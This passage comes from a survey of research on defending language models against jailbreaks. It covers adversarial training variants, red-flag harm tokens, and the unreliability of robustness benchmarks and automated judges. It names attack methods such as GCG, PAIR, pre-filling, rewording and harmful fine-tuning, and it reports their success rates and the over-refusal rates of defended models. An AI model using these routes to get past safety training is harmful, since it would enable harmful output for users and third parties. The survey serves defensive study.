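ER-CAT's results are mixed. With ER-CAT instead of CAT, Vicuna-7B's preference rate rose from 37% to 65%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama2-7B, ER-CAT was more robust and almost as useful. On Llama-3.1-8B, usefulness dropped from 46% to 30% with little change in robustness. It is also hard to attribute the gains to the penalty, because Fu and Wang weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight alone could make Vicuna more useful and less robust. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which they suspect is because the optimizer rescales the gradients.

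### More attacks and larger models

An attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. Dékány and colleagues therefore counted a request as broken if any of seven attempts succeeded: the plain request, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and two more rewording attacks, PAP and TAP. They tested the released CAT model for Zephyr and retrained the others with the public code. The first three columns give rates in percent before and after CAT.

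| Model | GCG | PAIR | Any of seven | Any of seven, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85 → 5 | 97.5 → 42.5 | 100 → 70 | 15 |
| Llama3-8B | 47.5 → 7.5 | 67.5 → 70 | 90 → 82.5 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 → 5 | 82.5 → 72.5 | 100 → 92.5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 → 12.5 | 97.5 → 65 | 100 → 82.5 | 7.5 |

CAT works on the larger models much as it did on the small ones. It stops most GCG attacks and nearly all human-written jailbreaks, which usually leave the request intact, but it stops far fewer attacks that reword the request. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32 billion parameters and is still small compared with current frontier models. Dékány and colleagues did not test CAPO, so they neither confirm nor contradict its perfect score on Phi-3-Mini.

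Dékány and colleagues found that the 4-bit precision used in the 2024 paper made CAT look more effective. When they trained and ran Zephyr without 4-bit precision, at least one attack worked on 90% of requests, compared with 67.5% for their 4-bit version.

Their own method, MixAT, also trains models against reworded requests. In half of the training batches, it paraphrases each harmful request with PAP, then applies the continuous attack to the paraphrase. Training Zephyr this way took 4 hours on two A100 GPUs, compared with 6 hours 40 minutes for CAT, because MixAT needs fewer updates. The last column of the table slightly overstates MixAT's robustness, since PAP is also one of the seven tests, but success rates for PAIR and TAP also fell to 7.5% or lower on all four models. Combining the two attacks on the same request worked better than alternating between them, which left 22.5% of requests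 vulnerable on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama3-8B. Over-refusal remained a problem. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 40.4% of XSTest's harmless requests after MixAT and 52.4% after CAT.

### Narrow training data

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors, Günnemann and Schwinn, with the 2024 paper, offers a general explanation for these failures. Models that withstand an elaborate optimized attack can still comply with a harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training may fail to find the worst shift around each training request, or that the training requests may not cover the ways people ask for harmful things. CAT addresses only the first problem, because it trains on a small fixed set of requests.

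Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more varied requests and then runs CAT on them. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can take a harmful answer and propose requests that might have led to it. An ordinary LLM only continues a text. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behavior, kept the 16 most effective, and trained on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

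They also prove that the average worst-case loss on the generated requests differs from the average on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is a bound on the loss and ε measures how far the diffusion model's requests are from the real distribution (this ε is not the limit on shifts). Nobody knows the real distribution of harmful requests, and the log-probabilities in CAT's loss have no fixed bound, so the theorem is more a motivation than a guarantee.

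The experiments are stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues attacked each model with 100 harmful requests and five methods, including an "inpainting" attack that itself uses a diffusion model. At least one method succeeded against Llama3-8B on 88% of requests after CAT and 36% after DAT. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 93% and 18%. The version of CAT used here differs from the 2024 version. It has no cut-offs and no limit on the size of the shifts, and its utility term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. DAT has the same changes, so the comparison is fair.

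Almost all of the difference comes from the inpainting attack, though, which uses the same technique that produced DAT's training data. The two methods are close on the other attacks. On Llama3-8B, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests after CAT and 8% after DAT, while PAIR succeeded on 13% after CAT and 8% after DAT. The five attacks don't include translating requests or putting them in the past tense, the two failures that motivated the work.

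Two ablations still support the diagnosis. Inpainting succeeded 22% of the time when the training data had 16 effective prompts per behavior, 54% when it had only one, and 61% when it had the 16 least effective prompts, so the kind of data matters more than the amount. Varied data alone is not enough, though. A model trained on the generated prompts without continuous attacks resisted inpainting, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request broke it 88% of the time.

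*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested translated requests on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 100. On Mistral, DAT reduced the average score for translated requests from 34.5 to 9.9. But the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, which shifts activations inside the model and generates no new requests, reached 11.3, and the two methods were even closer on the other two models. Wider training data therefore seems to add little protection against translated requests, at least in these tests.

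Requests disguised as programming tasks were harder to stop. DAT reduced the score only from 23.3 to 19.4 on Qwen2.5-7B, with similarly small gains on the other two models. It also made Llama-3-8B refuse 27.4% of the harmless requests in a test of borderline cases, up from 10.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness against disguised requests to the attack used in training, which pushes the model towards one fixed harmful answer and so exposes it to only one way of failing. Their alternative drops the fixed answer and searches for many shifts inside the model that each change its behavior differently. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the score for the disguised requests to 6.3.

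## Red flag tokens and the measurement of robustness

CAT and CAPO train a model to refuse even when someone has shifted its embeddings. In February 2025, Gidel and four co-authors proposed a defense that leaves the harmful answer alone and has the model mark it. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, reserve one token as a red flag and train the model to emit it when its output is harmful or about to become so. The software that runs the model can then block the answer. (The publication list on Mila's *Leo Schwinn* page also has the paper under a later title, with "mitigation" in place of "detection".)

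They object that refusal training demands a very large change, because the model has to move its probability from one kind of answer to a completely different one when a request is harmful. This conflicts with its training to continue text and follow instructions. Refusals may also be fragile once an answer has begun. An LLM writes each token as a continuation of the text so far, so after an agreeable opening phrase the most likely continuation may be the rest of the harmful answer. Some services let users write the opening themselves, a feature called pre-filling. The model can produce a red flag token at any point, including after it has failed to refuse.

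### How the training works

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5 and the third version of Mistral-7B. All three already had unused special tokens, so Xhonneux and colleagues turned one of these into the flag. They took harmful requests from HarmBench's training set and collected 32 harmful answers to each by disabling the models' refusals. For each training example, the program picks a random position i in the answer, usually near the start, and inserts the flag there. With p for the model in training and p₀ for the original model, the loss is:

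```
flag      =  − Σ (j = k to i)  log p(flag | request, answer before j)
after     =  KL( p(rest of answer | request, answer before i, flag),
                 p₀(rest of answer | request, answer before i) )
ordinary  =  KL( p(answer | ordinary request), p₀(answer | ordinary request) )

loss      =  3 · flag + 1 · after + 8 · ordinary
```

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. If k is 16 and i is 30, the flag term makes the flag more likely at every position from 16 to 30, and the after term keeps the rest of the answer close to what the original model would have written. The ordinary term does the same for answers to 5,000 harmless prompts. Unlike CAT's loss, this loss has no term that pushes the model towards refusing.

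The flag has a minimum position k because a model that learns to flag immediately after the request is in effect classifying the request, and it then tends to flag its own refusals too. Xhonneux and colleagues set k to 16 for Llama and Mistral and to 0 for Phi. In about half of the examples, they hide the request and the start of the answer from the tokens after the flag, which encourages the model to store that information at the flag itself.

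In the experiments, a program checks the flag's probability at each step and counts the answer as harmful once the probability passes a threshold, even if the model hasn't emitted the flag. The threshold is 0.1% for Llama and Phi and 1% for Mistral. These are low thresholds. If the flag had a probability of 0.1% at each of 100 positions, ordinary sampling would produce it in only about 10% of answers.

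### How well the flag works

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and 159 harmless ones. They counted a defense as successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold. The models with the flag stopped nearly all attacks that used pre-filling or asked the same question up to 16 times, and their scores on MMLU and ARC stayed close to the originals. The paper shows the detection rates and these scores only in charts. It also plots false alarms against detections, but only for models that an attacker has fine-tuned. With only 159 harmless requests, even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

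On Llama, CAT did clearly worse than the flag against pre-filling at similar utility, which fits the objection to refusal training. But a simpler baseline, which trains the flag only at the first position of the answer, did about as well as the full method against both attacks. The evidence for training the flag at varying positions comes from a different test.

In that test, the attacker fine-tunes the model on about 100 harmful examples through a provider's fine-tuning service. Xhonneux and colleagues had stored their own training as a separate set of LoRA matrices, which the provider can add back after the attack. The version with varying positions still detected harmful answers, while the first-position version did much worse. CAT's matrices also restored much of the robustness, and combining them with the flag worked well. The flag did little damage to legitimate fine-tuning. After training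 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 61.0%. It scored 62.2% with the flag matrices added once and 59.4% with them added twice.

Attacks on the model's internals were harder to stop. Disabling the refusal mechanism suppressed the flag on Mistral and Phi but not on Llama, and unlimited continuous attacks got coherent harmful answers from Mistral. Gidel and his coauthors also acknowledge that they did little tuning and that what the flag marks as harmful depends on the training data.

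The tests leave out PAIR and other attacks that reword the request, which CAT handled worst. They also leave out GCG, because it could not break the original Llama-3.2-3B. And they don't compare the flag with the obvious alternative, a separate classifier that reads the model's output. Xhonneux and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that the flag needs no second model and should improve as the model does, so that a model able to answer in a rare language could also recognise harm in it.

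### Who reads the flag

CAT changes the model's answers, so its protection is part of the weights and is copied with them. The flag adds a signal that has no effect unless some software acts on it. The paper therefore assumes that a provider runs the model and checks its output before the user sees it. A service that displays answers word by word would have to hold some text back.

With an open-weight model, the user controls the software that reads the flag. They can delete the flag or set its probability to zero, and the rest of the answer stays intact because the training is designed to preserve it. Xhonneux and colleagues exclude this setting for that reason. CAT doesn't protect open weights against a determined user either, but that user has to attack the model rather than just ignore a token. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still use the flag, because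 the company controls the software that reads it.

### Robustness without a clear definition

Comparing such defenses requires a reliable count of successful attacks. Two position papers from early 2025, both with Gidel among the authors, argue that the field doesn't have one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from the usual definition of robustness:

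```
worst case at x  =  max over x′ in C(x) of  distance( f(x), f(x′) )
```

Here f is the model and C(x) is the set of permitted alterations of the input x. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, which is at least as bad as what the attack found, and a mathematical certificate gives an upper bound. For an image classifier, researchers can define the permitted alterations and check whether the label changed. For an LLM, there is no agreed distance between two answers, no natural limit on the prompt, and no certificate that works at this scale. Researchers therefore have only the lower bound from attacks. Automated text attacks are weak, and people were still finding jailbreaks they missed, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

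Tests of language models also lack a useful sanity check that exists for image classifiers. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by replacing the picture, so if a defense appears to withstand this, the test must be faulty. Automated text attacks have no limit on their changes either, but they often fail even on undefended models.

Schwinn and colleagues add that benchmark scores reflect developers' design choices as well as robustness. HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Companies also change proprietary models without explanation, so when an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or a filter now blocks that attack.

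They propose studying narrow problems separately. A benchmark could test only whether a model produces slurs, which is much easier to check than harmfulness in general. Or researchers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden input, and measure whether an attack can extract the key. The second design seems particularly useful because a solution is known to exist, so any failure must come from the attack. They also ask for public leaderboards, more work on open models, and research access to fixed versions of proprietary ones. They promised to review their own arguments after a year or more.

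### Noise at each stage of a test

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examine the testing procedure stage by stage, beginning with the datasets, which usually contain 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many papers use only part of a dataset. The smallest subset they cite has 40 requests and comes from the 2024 paper on CAT, which four of them, including Schwinn, co-wrote.

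Llama2-7B begins every answer with an invisible whitespace token. In tests of attack optimization, GCG succeeded on 91% of requests to this model when the program accounted for the token and 63% when it didn't. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat format, numerical precision and token filter, and fell to 47% without the system message.

Most automated attacks try to make the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues also measured how likely models were to begin this way when answering a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. The opening was extremely unlikely for CAT and several other defended models, probably because their training had used harmful answers with the same opening. An attack that aims for this phrase could then fail even if the model would comply in other words. They make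 this argument about R2D2, which resists GCG and AutoDAN but not PAIR, and CAT's results have a similar pattern. Some of CAT's apparent robustness to GCG may therefore come from the low probability of this one phrase.

The paper has no measurements of its own on response generation. Most tests always take the most likely next token, whereas chatbots sample. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a test that takes the most likely token may never show it, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the judge, the program that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack with 100 attempts appears to succeed 63% of the time against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

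Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 answers. Their disagreement varied with the attack and the model, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. Such errors can change a conclusion. On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by roughly 87.5% to 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). With human judges, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38).

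Their recommendations follow from these problems:

- use larger datasets, and the whole dataset where possible
- document chat formats, precision and other settings
- compare attacks at equal cost or equal success
- report over-refusal alongside safety
- sample several answers per request, use more than one judge, and check about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense

They concede that small datasets make research cheaper and are enough when an effect is large. CAT's reduction of GCG's success on Mistral is large enough, but many differences between defenses are not.

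### How often the judges are wrong

Beyer and colleagues could show that two judges disagreed, but not which one was right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn, Moritz Ladenburger and colleagues including Gidel, compares judges' verdicts with human ratings. The team ran five attacks on four open models and collected answers that StrongREJECT's judge had marked as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. Incorrect instructions also counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply.

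People found 1,437 of the answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives 78%, but it seems to have swapped the two percentages, since it also reports that low ratings were the most common.) The paper then tests four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier, which the 2024 paper used for CAT, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

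The "coin flip" in the title refers to accuracy on a hard selection of answers, all of which one judge had already marked as harmful, rightly or wrongly. Most of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily were therefore missing, and accuracy on all answers would be higher. The selection is still the right one for checking claimed successes, since those are also answers that a judge has marked as harmful.

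The judge's errors matter most for Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack and the lowest after correction. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right, so a precision of 22% reduces a reported rate of 80% to about 18%. The paper recommends collecting several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first. If errors were independent, ten positive verdicts at that precision would include at least one real success 92% of the time, but more would be needed if the judge repeated the same mistake.

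*A Coin Flip for Safety* also introduces ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which judges assess answers more accurately. Their average accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with 57% or 53% on the full set (the paper gives both figures). The study did not test adversarially trained models, whose unusual answers might be even harder to judge.

### The case for testing real systems

Narrow benchmarks would avoid many of these errors, but they could also miss what attackers actually do, an objection Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves. A deployed chatbot has filters and monitoring around the model, so testing the model alone reveals little about the whole system. People, not automated attacks, found that past-tense and polite rewordings can defeat safety training. Models also change so quickly that a solution to a simplified problem may be obsolete before anyone needs it.

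Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, discuss a stronger form of this view, on which the messiness is a sign of progress. Researchers used to study tiny changes to images, a simplified problem that was still hard enough to drive progress, and now they study attacks that people might carry out in practice. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a serious weakness in a real system is valuable even without a precise measure of harm. But they think research that aims at scientific understanding should use well-defined problems, and that papers should state which of these two purposes they have. They argue that if the field can't make progress on carefully limited problems, it has little hope of making progress on open-ended ones.

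They reply similarly to the suggestion that layers of filters may be enough protection. Such systems do protect users, but they are complex and secret, so outsiders struggle to test them. Newer models may also be harder to break on average without being any safer in the worst case.

CAT's results still partly support the case for broad testing, because a benchmark that only added strings to harmful requests would not have revealed CAT's weakness against reworded ones.
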